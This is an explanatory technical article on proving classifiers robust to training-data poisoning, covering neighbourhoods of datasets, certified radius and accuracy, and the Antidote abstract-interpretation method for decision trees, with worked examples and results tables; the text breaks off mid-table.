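# Certifying machine learners against training-data poisoning: proofs that cover every nearby training set

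## What does it mean to prove a learner robust to every nearby training set?

A training set is a collection of examples, each an input with a label. A learner is a procedure that takes a training set and returns a model, which assigns labels to new inputs. Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion, deletion or alteration of training examples to change what the model does. Anyone who can influence the examples therefore has some influence over the model, even without touching the software.

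Suppose a company trains a malware detector on files its customers submit, each labelled harmless or malicious. An attacker who wants to get one particular program past the detector submits a few dozen files, crafted so that the resulting model will label that program harmless. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that opening a user account can be enough to do this, without any break-in. In the paper's attack on a set of IMDB film reviews, adding just 3% poisoned data raised a classifier's error from 12% to 23%.

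A certificate is a proof for one input that no poisoning attack of a stated size can have changed the label. The company could instead test its detector against every attack in the literature, but it would learn little about new attacks from those tests.

### Robustness at a single input

Write T for the training set at hand and L for the learner, so that L(T) is the model and L(T)(x) is the label it gives to an input x. Next, fix a neighbourhood of T, written Δ(T): the set of all training sets that the attacker's allowed changes connect to T. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, call x robust to poisoning if

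L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in Δ(T).

Retraining the learner on any dataset in the neighbourhood gives x the same label. This property is local to x, so the retrained models may label other inputs very differently, and a certificate for one file gives the company no information about the next.

Most work on robustness in machine learning keeps the model fixed and considers small changes to the input x. Here x stays fixed and the training set changes, so a proof has to reason about the whole training procedure. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) still described this problem as comparatively under-explored.

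The definition assumes that L is deterministic, but neural-network training normally starts from random parameters and shuffles the data randomly. The usual remedy is to fix the random seed and treat it as part of L. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) distinguishes an attacker who knows the seed and can tailor the poison to it from a weaker attacker who faces fresh randomness at retraining. A certificate for a fixed seed covers the attacker who knows that seed.

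Most certificates in the field guarantee only that a label will not change, and an unchanged label can be wrong. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, give the extreme case of a learner that ignores its data and always answers "negative", which meets this guarantee under any attack. They offer a stronger guarantee, that the label is correct, but it holds only if the true labelling rule belongs to a class of functions named in advance, and nobody knows such a class for real malware.

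### Which dataset sits at the centre

The company does not have the clean training set, C. It has only T, which may contain crafted files. Any proof therefore has to start from T, and it is useful only if C lies in the neighbourhood of T that the proof covers.

Drews and colleagues use the removal neighbourhood, with a poisoning budget n, the largest number of changes the attacker is assumed to make:

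Δₙ(T) = {T′ ⊆ T : |T ∖ T′| ≤ n}.

Δₙ(T) contains every dataset that can be made by deleting at most n examples from T. The neighbourhood is defined by deletion because the attacker added files. If the attacker did nothing except add up to n files, deleting exactly those files gives back C, so C is in Δₙ(T). The company does not need to know which of the datasets is C. A certificate then establishes that L(C)(x) = L(T)(x), so the detector gives x the same label it would have given without the attack.

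Suppose the attacker also got one honest file deleted. The clean dataset C then contains an example that the training set T lacks. Deleting examples from T cannot recover it, so a certificate that considers only such deletions does not cover this attack. To cover it, the neighbourhood must also include datasets made by adding examples to T. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) defines a neighbourhood of this kind for records that nobody collected, such as those of an under-surveyed group. The paper is about bias more than attacks, but its neighbourhood also holds the datasets that could have existed had nothing gone wrong.

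Four neighbourhoods do most of the work in the literature.

| Neighbourhood of T | T′ belongs to it if | Attack it covers when T is the poisoned set |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | deleting at most n examples from T gives T′ | inserting up to n examples |
| Symmetric difference | at most n insertions and deletions, counted together, turn T into T′ | any mix of up to n insertions and deletions |
| Replacement | swapping at most n examples of T for arbitrary others gives T′ | rewriting up to n examples, inputs and labels alike |
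| Label flips | T′ has the same inputs as T and at most n different labels | relabelling up to n examples |

Except for removal, these relations are symmetric: if T′ is within n changes of T, then T is within n changes of T′. So Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, can measure an attack by the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned sets without worrying much about which one the defender holds. But the strength of the certificate can still depend on which set that is. A successful poisoner may leave the predicted label of x unchanged but bring the prediction close to changing, so that a proof that would have succeeded on C fails on T. Balcan and colleagues allow for this in their setting, where an attacker can't cause a confident mistake but can cause a loss of confidence on a chosen input.

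The same n also means different things in different rows. Altering one example counts as two changes in the symmetric difference, one deletion and one insertion, so a certificate for a symmetric difference of nine covers nine inserted files but only four altered ones. A replacement certificate does not cover even one insertion on its own, because every dataset in that neighbourhood has the same size as T. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) assumes an attacker who can rewrite examples but not add or remove any, and its framework can also limit how far each rewritten example moves from the original. Label flips are the mildest of the four threats. Every set within n flips is also within n replacements, and every set within n replacements is within a symmetric difference of 2n. A certificate for a larger neighbourhood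 therefore also covers the smaller ones inside it, but a certificate for a smaller neighbourhood does not extend to a larger one.

T alone does not determine the right value of n. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) give the example of a spam filter whose owners check a small portion of the emails by hand, estimate that up to 2% are mislabelled, and set n to 2% of the dataset. They say the choice is a judgement, best made with people who know the domain. This seems reasonable for honest labelling errors. It is less reliable against an attacker, because some effective attacks insert only correctly labelled examples, which a label check would not catch.

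### One prediction or the average

Steinhardt and colleagues also describe a certified defence, but they bound a different quantity, the average test loss. In their setting, the attacker adds a fraction ε of poisoned points, and the defender discards outliers and trains on the rest. They calculate an approximate upper limit on the average test loss that any such attack can cause. This assumes that the dataset is large enough for the loss on the clean training data to track the loss on new data, and that discarding outliers does not much change what the model learns from the clean data.

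Their results show how much such a bound can depend on the defence. They first assumed that the defender knew the true centre of each class. With 30% poisoned data added, they could certify an error of at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens) and 10% on Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish), and none of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, as any real defender must, an attacker adding the same 30% raised the error on MNIST-1-7 to 40%.

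A limit on average error may be what somebody running a service wants, but it does little for the company with the malware detector. The attacker cares about one file, and a 7% error rate allows that file to be among the misclassified. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) moved the guarantee to individual predictions by giving, for each test input, a number of label flips that cannot change the answer. Levine and Feizi then did the same for insertions and deletions. These guarantees concern one given x and one given T, so they don't need to assume that the test inputs resemble the training data.

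### Certified radius and certified accuracy

Neighbourhoods grow with the budget, so a certificate at budget n also holds at every smaller budget. The certified radius, ρ, is the largest budget at which a method can prove that the prediction for x does not change. A radius of zero gives no protection, since it guarantees only that retraining on T itself gives the same prediction.

Researchers summarise results over a whole test set with certified accuracy. At budget n, this is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a radius of at least n. If the detector gets eight of ten test files right, with radii 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 6 and 9, certified accuracy is 80% at budget 0, 60% at budget 1, 50% at budget 2 and 30% at budget 3. The two misclassified files never count, however large their radii. Median certified robustness is the budget at which certified accuracy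 has fallen to 50%, here 2. It does not exist for a model that is right less than half the time without an attack. One of Levine and Feizi's models, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, is right only 44.52% of the time without an attack, and they list no median for it.

Certified accuracy also gives a lower bound on accuracy across the test set under attack. If half the test files are correctly labeled and certified at budget 2, then every training set within that budget gives a model that labels at least those files correctly. The bound is pessimistic because, as Levine and Feizi note, it lets the attacker use the full budget separately against each test input. A real attacker usually has to poison the data once for all test inputs, so accuracy under any single attack may well be higher.

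### Sound and complete

Each input also has a true radius, the largest budget at which the prediction cannot change, whether or not anyone can prove it. A method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that could change, so ρ never exceeds the true radius. It is complete if it certifies every prediction that cannot change. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a method can be sound by certifying nothing or complete by certifying everything.

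A certificate must be sound, because an unsound one gives false assurance. Researchers give up completeness to save computing time. Drews and colleagues describe their method as "sound but necessarily incomplete", which is also true of most other methods. When the bound used by Rosenfeld and colleagues is too loose to determine which label wins, their method still outputs a label but certifies it against zero flips.

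When an incomplete method fails to find a proof, some neighbouring dataset may really change the label, or the method's approximations may be too coarse to rule that out. Low certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a learner is fragile. Telling the two cases apart requires a complete method, which takes a lot of computation. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) presents the first sound and complete method for models trained by gradient steps, and demonstrates it on small linear models.

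### Why not retrain on all of them?

One can apply the definition directly by training a model on every dataset in the neighbourhood, running each model on x, and comparing the labels. This method is sound and complete.

Drews and colleagues calculate how much work it would take to train a tree on every nearby dataset. With 13 training examples and up to two removals, there are 92 datasets, made up of the original, 13 with one example removed, and 78 with two removed. A laptop could train those 92 trees almost instantly. With 1,000 examples and up to ten removals, there are about 10²³ datasets, and training a thousand trees per second would take trillions of years. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 training images. Allowing up to 50 removals gives about 10¹⁴¹ datasets, and allowing up to 192, less than 1.5% of the images, gives about 10⁴³².

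With two possible labels, there are as many ways to flip the labels of ten examples out of 1,000 as there are to remove ten examples. Allowing insertions makes the neighbourhood infinite if even one feature can take any real value, because an inserted example can be anything.

It is also unsafe to check only the extreme cases, such as the datasets with exactly n examples missing, because in general removing one example may change a label and removing a second may change it back. Testing a random sample of neighbours may disprove robustness by finding a dataset that changes the label, but if a million models out of 10²³ agree, that does not prove that the rest do.

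A usable proof therefore has to cover all the nearby training sets without checking each one. The two main cases are decision trees, where one can run the learner on a compact description of all the datasets together, and voting ensembles, where each change to the data can affect only a few voters.

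## How can a decision-tree learner be run on all nearby datasets at once?

A decision tree labels an input by putting it through a series of yes-or-no tests. In a malware detector, one test might be whether a file is larger than two megabytes. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the label.

Decision-tree learners choose their tests by counting labels, and a few missing examples can change a count only slightly. Suppose nine training examples reach a leaf, seven of them white and two black. If an attacker contributed up to two of the nine, at least five honest white examples remain and at most two honest black ones, so the label is white and there is no need to try every possible pair. It is harder to account for the attacker's examples also changing the tests, because different examples may then reach the leaf. Antidote, a tool by Drews and colleagues, handles both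 effects by running the learner once on a single compact description of all the datasets in the removal neighbourhood Δₙ(T).

### Choosing a split

An example with 13 training points on a line illustrates the method. The points at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are white, and the points at 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black. The tree may contain a single test of the form x ≤ c, which splits the points into a left group and a right group.

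A good split produces groups in which most examples share a label. The standard CART algorithm measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity. If pᵢ is the share of examples in T with label i, then

G(T) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

This is the probability that two random draws from T, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 when all the labels agree and 1/2 when two labels are equally common. For a test φ, write T_φ for the examples that pass it and T_¬φ for those that fail. The score of the test is the impurity of the two groups, weighted by their sizes:

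score(T, φ) = |T_φ| · G(T_φ) + |T_¬φ| · G(T_¬φ).

The learner selects the test with the lowest score. With two labels, a group of w white and b black examples adds 2wb/(w + b) to a test's score. The test x ≤ 10 puts seven white and two black points on the left, which add 28/9, or about 3.11. The four points on the right are all black and add nothing. The test x ≤ 11 moves one more black point to the left, so its score is 2 · 7 · 3/10 = 4.2. Drews and colleagues report about 3.2 for this test, which looks like a slip, since their own formula gives 4.2. The learner selects x ≤ 10 with either number. An input of 5 goes left, where seven of the nine points are white, so the tree labels it white.

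To build a deeper tree, the learner splits each group again as if it were a new dataset. The procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best split at each stage without checking whether a worse split would allow a better tree later.

### Following a single path

A certificate concerns one input x, which reaches only one leaf of a tree. The learner chooses the tests in other branches from examples that are no longer on x's path, so those tests cannot affect the label of x. The proof can therefore ignore them and doesn't have to describe every tree that could be learned from the datasets in Δₙ(T). Describing them all would be hard, because a tree with four levels of tests can have 16 leaves, and a slightly different training set may produce a tree of a different shape.

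Drews and colleagues therefore rewrite the learner so that it builds only the path that x follows. It takes T, x and a maximum depth d, and repeats these steps up to d times:

1. If all the remaining examples have the same label, stop.
2. Find the test with the lowest score among those that put at least one example on each side. If there is no such test, stop.
3. Discard the examples that fall on the other side of the test from x.

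The output is the most common label among the examples that remain, which is the label the full tree would have given x. The learner stores only a shrinking set of examples and the latest test, rather than a whole tree. A proof about every dataset in Δₙ(T) therefore only has to track which examples could remain. Each input that needs a certificate requires a separate run.

### Running a program on many inputs at once

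Abstract interpretation, introduced by Patrick and Radhia Cousot in 1977, is a technique for proving facts about every run of a program without executing each run. It replaces the program's data with descriptions that each stand for many possible values, and replaces each operation with one that works on these descriptions.

Intervals are the simplest descriptions of numbers. If a program computes 2x + 1 and x lies in [3, 5], one calculation on the endpoints shows that the result lies in [7, 11] for all of the infinitely many possible values of x. A replacement operation is sound if the description it returns includes every result the original operation could produce. If every operation is sound, so is the whole run, because each step starts from a description that covers every case that could actually occur.

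The description may also include results that cannot occur. If x is in [3, 5], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [3, 5] − [3, 5] = [−2, 2], because it treats the two x's as independent. The true answer is always 0. This imprecision never makes a proof wrong, but it can prevent the method from finding one, and it matters a great deal for the 13 points.

### One pair for all the datasets

Drews and colleagues represent a set of datasets as a pair ⟨T, n⟩, which stands for every subset of T with at most n examples missing. That is the removal neighbourhood Δₙ(T), so the representation is exact at the start. With n = 2, the 92 datasets near the 13 points are represented by the list of 13 points and the number 2. Later operations change only the list and the number.

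A pair cannot represent every collection of datasets exactly. Suppose the examples that remain on x's path could be just a or just b. The smallest pair that covers both cases is ⟨{a, b}, 1⟩, which also covers the dataset that contains both a and b.

The first operation on a pair restricts it to the examples that pass a test φ:

⟨T, n⟩_φ = ⟨T_φ, min(n, |T_φ|)⟩.

If a dataset lacks at most n examples of T, then the part of it that passes φ lacks at most n examples of T_φ. That part is described by the pair ⟨T_φ, min(n, |T_φ|)⟩, with the minimum because no one can remove more examples than T_φ contains. Restricting to the examples that fail φ works the same way. Each pair is exact for its own group, but together they include datasets the attacker can't produce, because they allow up to n removals from each group and the attacker has only n in total.

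### Bounding the class shares

Next, the method needs a range for the share of each label. Let cᵢ be the number of examples in T with label i. The simple version in Drews and colleagues bounds the top and bottom of the fraction separately:

[ max(0, cᵢ − n) / |T| , min(cᵢ, |T| − n) / (|T| − n) ].

In the left group of x ≤ 10, with seven white points, two black points and n = 2, this puts the white share in [5/9, 1]. The lower end is needlessly low because it subtracts two white points from the numerator but still counts them in the denominator. Removing two white points leaves five white points out of seven, or 5/7.

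One gets the best possible interval by asking which removals are worst and which are best for label i. If a examples with label i and b others go missing, the share becomes (cᵢ − a)/(|T| − a − b). In their later paper on biased data, Meyer and colleagues show with partial derivatives that this share falls as a rises and rises as b rises. The lowest share therefore comes from spending the budget on label i, and the highest from spending it on the other labels:

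[ (cᵢ − min(n, cᵢ)) / (|T| − min(n, cᵢ)) , cᵢ / (|T| − min(n, |T| − cᵢ)) ].

If n is large enough to empty the group, the interval is [0, 1]. For the left group of x ≤ 10, the white share now lies in [5/7, 1] and the black share in [0, 2/7]. Actual datasets reach both ends of each interval. For example, removing the black points at 0 and 4 makes the group entirely white.

### Finding every split that might be best

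To score a test, the abstract learner puts these intervals into the ordinary formula for the score. Impurity becomes a sum of products of intervals, and the size of a group becomes [|T| − n, |T|]. For x ≤ 10, the white points contribute

[5/7, 1] × (1 − [5/7, 1]) = [5/7, 1] × [0, 2/7] = [0, 2/7]

to the impurity of the left group. The black points contribute the same amount, for a total of [0, 4/7]. The left group has between seven and nine points, so its part of the score is [0, 36/7]. The right group stays black whatever the attacker did and contributes 0. The score of x ≤ 10 therefore lies somewhere in [0, 36/7], or about [0, 5.14].

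Different datasets may have different best splits, so the abstract learner has to return a set of tests. It uses the lowest upper end of any test's score interval as a cut-off and keeps every test whose lower end is no higher. This set includes the best test for every dataset in the neighbourhood. On any such dataset, the test with the lowest upper end scores no more than the cut-off, and the best test scores no more than that test because lower scores are better. The best test's lower end is no higher than its score, so the method keeps it. The same holds for every test tied for best, so the proof does not depend on how the learner breaks ties.

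This argument can fail when a test puts only a few examples on one side. The test x ≤ 0 puts one black point on the left. If that point is missing, the test puts everything on the right, and the learner cannot use it. A test that the learner cannot use on some dataset does not bound the best score there, so its upper end cannot serve as the cut-off. The learner therefore takes the cut-off only from tests with more than n examples on each side, which remain usable on every nearby dataset. The candidates still include any test that is usable on at least one nearby dataset. If no test is usable on all of them, the learner keeps all the candidates and also allows for the possibility that it finds no test and stops.

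For the 13 points and n = 2, eight tests are used to set the cut-off. Four others, with thresholds 0, 1, 12 and 13, can be candidates but are not used to set it.

### Keeping the examples on x's side

Once the abstract learner has its candidate tests, it discards the examples on the wrong side of each. If x passes the test φ, what remains is ⟨T, n⟩_φ, and if x fails it, what remains is ⟨T, n⟩_¬φ. With several candidates there are several pairs, and the basic version of the method merges them into one. This operation is the join:

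⟨T₁, n₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨T₂, n₂⟩ = ⟨T₁ ∪ T₂, max(|T₁ ∖ T₂| + n₂, |T₂ ∖ T₁| + n₁)⟩.

A dataset from the first pair lacks at most n₁ examples of T₁. It may also lack the |T₂ ∖ T₁| examples that are only in T₂, so it lacks at most n₁ + |T₂ ∖ T₁| examples of the union. Likewise, a dataset from the second pair lacks at most n₂ + |T₁ ∖ T₂|. The maximum of the two bounds covers both cases.

The join is easier to work out from the size of the smallest dataset in each pair, which is |T₁| − n₁ for ⟨T₁, n₁⟩ and |T₂| − n₂ for ⟨T₂, n₂⟩. The join takes the union of the two lists and allows enough removals to get down to the smaller of these sizes. Joining a large leaf with a small one therefore produces a large list and allows many removals, so the result covers many datasets that neither leaf could contain.

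### When the learner might stop early

The learner stops as soon as all its remaining examples have the same label. Some of the datasets a pair represents may meet this condition when others do not, so the abstract learner has to account for both stopping and continuing.

For each label i, the learner counts the examples in T with other labels. If there are more than n, no dataset the pair represents can consist entirely of label i. If there are r ≤ n, a pure dataset must lack all r of them, so the new pair contains only the examples with label i and a budget of n − r further removals. In the left group of x ≤ 10, removing both black points uses the whole budget of two and leaves one pure white dataset, with seven points. No pure black dataset is possible, because it would require removing all seven white points.

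For the runs that continue, the method keeps the original pair. This is sound but slightly imprecise, because the pair still includes the pure datasets. A similar branch handles the case where the learner finds no usable test. At the end, the method joins the pairs from every point where the learner may have stopped.

### The test that yields a certificate

Let ⟨T′, n′⟩ be the pair that remains at the end. Every step was sound, so for any dataset in Δₙ(T), the examples the real learner would have left on x's path form one of the datasets that ⟨T′, n′⟩ represents. The abstract learner then computes the interval for each label's share. A label dominates if the lower end of its interval is strictly above the upper end of every other label's. By the soundness theorem of Drews and colleagues, if some label dominates, then x is robust, meaning that the learner gives x that label on every dataset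 in Δₙ(T).

With the optimal intervals, the test comes down to whole numbers. Label i dominates exactly when

cᵢ − n′ > cⱼ for every other label j.

The winning label must lead each rival by more than n′, the number of examples that may be missing. A lead of exactly n′ isn't enough, because the attacker could have produced a tie.

If no label dominates, the method returns no certificate.

The argument does not depend much on the attacker's changes being insertions. Meyer and colleagues extend it to datasets that have examples missing or labels flipped, mostly by replacing the formula for the class shares. If up to m examples are missing from T, then the original dataset is T with up to m additions, and the share of label i lies in

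[ cᵢ / (|T| + m) , (cᵢ + m) / (|T| + m) ].

If up to m labels are wrong, the share lies in

[ (cᵢ − min(m, cᵢ)) / |T| , (cᵢ + min(m, |T| − cᵢ)) / |T| ].

For the left group of x ≤ 10, with m = 2, the white share lies in [7/11, 9/11] if points are added and in [5/9, 1] if labels are flipped. Adding a black point reduces white's lead by one, while flipping a white point to black reduces it by two.

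The formula for additions covers infinitely many datasets, but within a group only an added example's label affects the count. When the learner keeps only the data on one side of a test, it also keeps only the possible additions that would land on that side. Meyer and colleagues can also combine the three kinds of change, applying additions first, then flips, then removals. They show that this order produces every dataset that any other order could.

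### Input 5 with two removals

Suppose an attacker may have contributed up to two of the 13 points, and we want to certify the label of input 5. Drews and colleagues point out that x ≤ 10 is still a best split whichever two points are removed. They then look at its left leaf, where the white share lies in [5/7, 1]. White leads there by five points, so removing two can't change the majority. If x ≤ 10 were the only candidate split, this would certify the label.

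The abstract learner cannot determine that x ≤ 10 is always the best split, because it computes only an interval of possible scores for each split. The interval for x ≤ 10 is [0, 5.14], which sets the cut-off at 5.14. The interval for x ≤ 11 is [1.25, 6.56], which starts below the cut-off, so the learner keeps x ≤ 11 too.

Input 5 goes left under both tests. The leaf for x ≤ 10 has nine points, and the leaf for x ≤ 11 has the same nine plus the black point at 11. Their join contains all ten points, seven white and three black, with a budget of max(0 + 2, 1 + 2) = 3, so up to three may be missing. In the worst case for white, four white and three black points remain, and white still dominates with a share of 4/7 against 3/7. Neither leaf could produce this combination with two removals, so the join includes a case that cannot occur, but the proof still succeeds.

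Certification depends on the choice of intervals. The simple version gives a white share of at least 4/10 and a black share of at most 3/7. Since 4/10 is below 3/7, white no longer dominates and the prediction can't be certified.

Other splits also survive. The table lists all 12 splits that put at least one of the 13 points on each side, with the optimal class-share intervals and n = 2. Thresholds 4, 5 and 6 divide the points the same way, so the table uses only 4. For each split, it compares the lower end of the abstract score with the lowest score that any nearby dataset produces.

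| Split | Score on all 13 points | Lower end of abstract score | True lowest score | Leaf that input 5 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 5.83 | 3.00 | 4.20 | 7 white, 5 black |
| x ≤ 1 | 6.45 | 2.67 | 4.80 | 6 white, 5 black |
| x ≤ 2 | 6.33 | 2.25 | 4.44 | 5 white, 5 black |
| x ≤ 3 | 5.94 | 1.71 | 3.75 | 4 white, 5 black |
| x ≤ 4 | 6.40 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 4 white, 4 black |
| x ≤ 7 | 6.10 | 0.80 | 3.43 | 4 white, 2 black |
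| x ≤ 8 | 5.52 | 0 | 2.67 | 5 white, 2 black |
| x ≤ 9 | 4.60 | 0 | 1.60 | 6 white, 2 black |
| x ≤ 10 | 3.11 | 0 | 0 | 7 white, 2 black |
| x ≤ 11 | 4.20 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 7 white, 3 black |
| x ≤ 12 | 5.09 | 2.22 | 3.11 | 7 white, 4 black |
| x ≤ 13 | 5.83 | 3.00 | 4.20 | 7 white, 5 black |

Every split's lower end is at most 3.00, below the cut-off of 5.14, so the method keeps all 12 splits. The union of their leaves is the full set of 13 points. The smallest leaf, for x ≤ 7, has six points, and two removals can reduce it to four, so the join must allow nine removals. The full set has seven white points and six black points. With up to nine missing, either colour could have any share from 0 to 1, so the method does not certify input 5.

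Antidote has a slower mode that keeps the leaves separate, but this does not help by itself. The leaf for x ≤ 4 has four points of each colour, so white has no lead there, and black is ahead in the leaf for x ≤ 3. Lowering the budget to one does not help either. The cut-off falls to 3.94 and three splits drop out, but x ≤ 3 remains a candidate, so the certified radius of input 5 is zero.

The true radius for input 5 is three, because the real learner labels it white on every dataset with up to three points missing. Removing the four points at 7, 8, 9 and 10 changes the label, because the best split is then x ≤ 3, which groups input 5 with the black points.

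The gap comes mainly from the interval arithmetic in the scores. For the split x ≤ 4, the right group has four white and four black points, so two removals can make the white share as low as 1/3 or as high as 2/3. The black share is always one minus the white share, so the product of the two is at least 2/9. But the formula multiplies [1/3, 2/3] by [1/3, 2/3] as if the shares could vary separately, and gets a minimum of 1/9. It also multiplies the lowest impurity by the smallest group size, even where no single dataset has both, and allows two removals on each side of the split instead of two in total. Together, these errors reduce the computed lowest score to 1.33, when the true value is 4.00.

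This example is small enough to calculate the scores exactly. A split's score depends on four counts, the white and black points on each side, and there are only 15 ways to share up to two removals among them. Removing points never raises a score, so the exact upper end for each split is its score on all 13 points. The cut-off becomes 3.11, the score of x ≤ 10. Seven of the 12 splits then drop out because their true lowest scores are above the cut-off. The old lower ends were all at most 3.00, so with them this cut-off would not have ruled out any splits.

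The five remaining splits have thresholds from 8 to 12. Each sends input 5 to a leaf where white leads by at least three points, and at most two points may be missing, so the method certifies the label if it keeps these leaves separate. Joining them gives 11 points with six removable, which makes white's lead of three too small. A proof in this example therefore requires both exact scores and separate leaves. For larger budgets, trying every way to share the removals would take a lot of computation, because the number of ways grows with the fourth power of n when there are two labels.

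## How much can the decision-tree proofs certify, and what limits them?

In the 13-point example, the abstract learner could not certify a label that survives any three removals. Larger datasets help, because two missing examples barely change a count in the thousands. But they also bring more possible splits and deeper trees, which make the method less precise. Drews and colleagues still got proofs for a fair proportion of real inputs, as long as the trees were shallow and the attacker's share of the data was small.

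### Where the precision goes

As the 13-point example showed, interval arithmetic treats linked quantities, such as the numerator and denominator of a class share, as independent, which makes the range of possible scores too wide. The method also doesn't carry forward which removals a split required when it moves to the next level of the tree. Suppose n = 64 and some split becomes the best only if 60 particular examples are missing. The abstract learner keeps that split as a candidate, moves to the group on x's side, and again allows any 64 examples there to be missing. An attacker who removed the 60 examples needed for that split could choose only four more.

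Depth makes this worse because the groups shrink while the poisoning budget stays the same. In MNIST-1-7, a budget of 64 images is about 0.5% of the 13,007 training images. If four levels of splits each divide the images evenly, the last group has about 813 images, and 64 is almost 8% of them. Some of this loss reflects real fragility, since an attacker can put all the poisoned images in one leaf.

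The join can lose more precision than any of the arithmetic. In an example from Drews and colleagues, nine of the 13 points remain on the path of input 4: white points at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and black points at 0 and 4. One of them may be missing. Suppose the candidate splits are x ≤ 3 and x ≤ 4. Input 4 fails x ≤ 3, which leaves the points at 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and passes x ≤ 4, which leaves the points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

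Each group has five points, of which one may be missing, so the smallest possible dataset has four points. The groups share only the point at 4, so their union has all nine, and the join has to allow five removals to include a dataset of four. The list of points is the same as before the split, but the budget has risen from one to five, so the description is less precise than if the learner had not split at all.

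### Keeping the leaves apart

Antidote's more precise variant, which Drews and colleagues call disjunctive, avoids the join by storing a list of pairs instead of one. When several splits survive the cut-off, each adds its own pair to the list, and every later operation applies to each pair separately. For any dataset in the neighbourhood, the real learner follows one sequence of splits, so at least one final pair covers the leaf it reaches. The method certifies x if the same label dominates in every final pair.

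In the example with input 4, this variant keeps two groups of five points, and one point may be missing from each. White leads four to one in the first group and three to two in the second. Removing one point could erase the second lead, so there is no certificate yet. But another split would start from five points with up to one missing, which is much better than nine points with up to five missing.

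The amount of computation grows with the number of pairs. If ten splits survive at every level, the list has ten pairs after one level and 10,000 after four. A longer list also makes the proof more likely to fail, because a single pair without a dominant label blocks the certificate, even if no real dataset would lead the learner to that pair.

Real-valued features make the list of tests much longer. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each pixel is either light or dark, it allows one test, for at most 784 tests. If each pixel has 256 grey levels, it allows up to 255 thresholds, for a total of up to about 200,000 tests. Many of these are nearly identical. Raising a threshold by one grey level may move only a few images to the other side, which hardly changes the score, while a budget of 64 removals widens the score intervals by much more. So when one threshold survives the cut-off, its neighbours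 tend to survive too.

Many learners also place the threshold midway between two neighbouring values in the data, so the threshold depends on which examples are present. With all 13 points present, the threshold between 4 and 7 is 5.5. If the point at 4 is missing, the threshold is midway between 3 and 7, at 5. An input of 5.2 goes left when the threshold is 5.5 and right when it is 5, and the proof has to cover both cases.

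### What Antidote certified

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on five datasets, using trees with maximum depths from 1 to 4. Three of the datasets were fairly small: Iris, which has flower measurements from three species, and two medical datasets about tumours, Mammographic Masses and Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer. The other two were versions of MNIST-1-7, one with grey levels, which Antidote treats as real numbers, and one with only light and dark pixels. For MNIST-1-7, they tried to certify 100 test images.

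For each dataset and depth, the researchers started at n = 1 and kept doubling the budget, each time retrying only the inputs they had just certified. Once every remaining input failed, they searched between the last two budgets for one where some inputs still succeeded. An input failed if Antidote finished without a proof, ran out of memory or took more than an hour. The main results count an input as certified if either variant succeeded.

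On the greyscale images, with trees of depth 2 and a budget of 64 poisoned examples, Antidote certified 38 of the 100 images. These proofs took about 800 seconds on average, and each covered about 10¹⁷⁴ training sets. Some inputs are much easier to certify. Antidote certified one image of a seven against 192 poisoned examples in 90 seconds.

The 38 images are those whose predicted label cannot change, whether or not it is correct, so this count is not quite certified accuracy. The difference is probably small here, because a depth-2 tree classifies about 97% of these digits correctly. The other 62 images may or may not be vulnerable.

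Keeping the leaves separate let Antidote prove more, but it took more time and memory. Tree depth and budget size most affected how well the tool scaled. Increasing either made the method less precise, so it found fewer proofs.

Antidote was a single-threaded prototype. At 800 seconds each, certifying all 2,163 MNIST-1-7 test images would take one thread about 20 days. Each input needs its own proof, so more processors would shorten that time. They would help less with deeper trees, because the number of pairs can grow exponentially with depth.

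### Missing records and wrong labels

Assuming that an attacker can insert any example is severe for many datasets. Sometimes people have a more specific worry, such as that a survey missed some low-income households or that managers gave some women unfairly low ratings. Meyer and colleagues built Antidote-P, a version of Antidote that certifies predictions against the kinds of error the user specifies. The user chooses missing records, wrong labels, fake records or a combination, sets a maximum number for each, and can restrict the errors to one group.

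The running example is a hiring decision tree trained on nine past applicants. It accepts anyone who scored above 3 on a test, and the company accepted four of the five past applicants who did. Suppose the company may have wrongly rejected up to one Black applicant. The only rejected applicant who scored above 3 was Black, so the true acceptance rate for those five is either 4/5 or 1, which is enough to certify that the tree accepts a new Black applicant with a score of 7. If any one of the nine labels could be wrong, in either direction, the rate could be as low as 3/5. The range is narrower under the first assumption because it rules out wrongful acceptances.

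Antidote-P uses the variant that keeps leaves apart. The tests used Adult Income (32,561 training records, predicting whether a person has a high income), COMPAS (4,629 records, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend) and Drug Consumption (1,262 records). For each dataset, the tree depth was the smallest at which another level added no more than one percentage point of accuracy: depth 2 for Adult Income and depth 1 for the other two.

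The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified, with the budget as a share of the training set. A dash means the run needed more than the available 96 GB of memory. The restricted rows cover wrong labels only for Black people with positive labels in COMPAS and women with negative labels in Adult Income.

| Possible error | Dataset | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records | Drug Consumption | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
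| Missing records | COMPAS | 81.9 | 52.9 | 45.3 | 9.2 |
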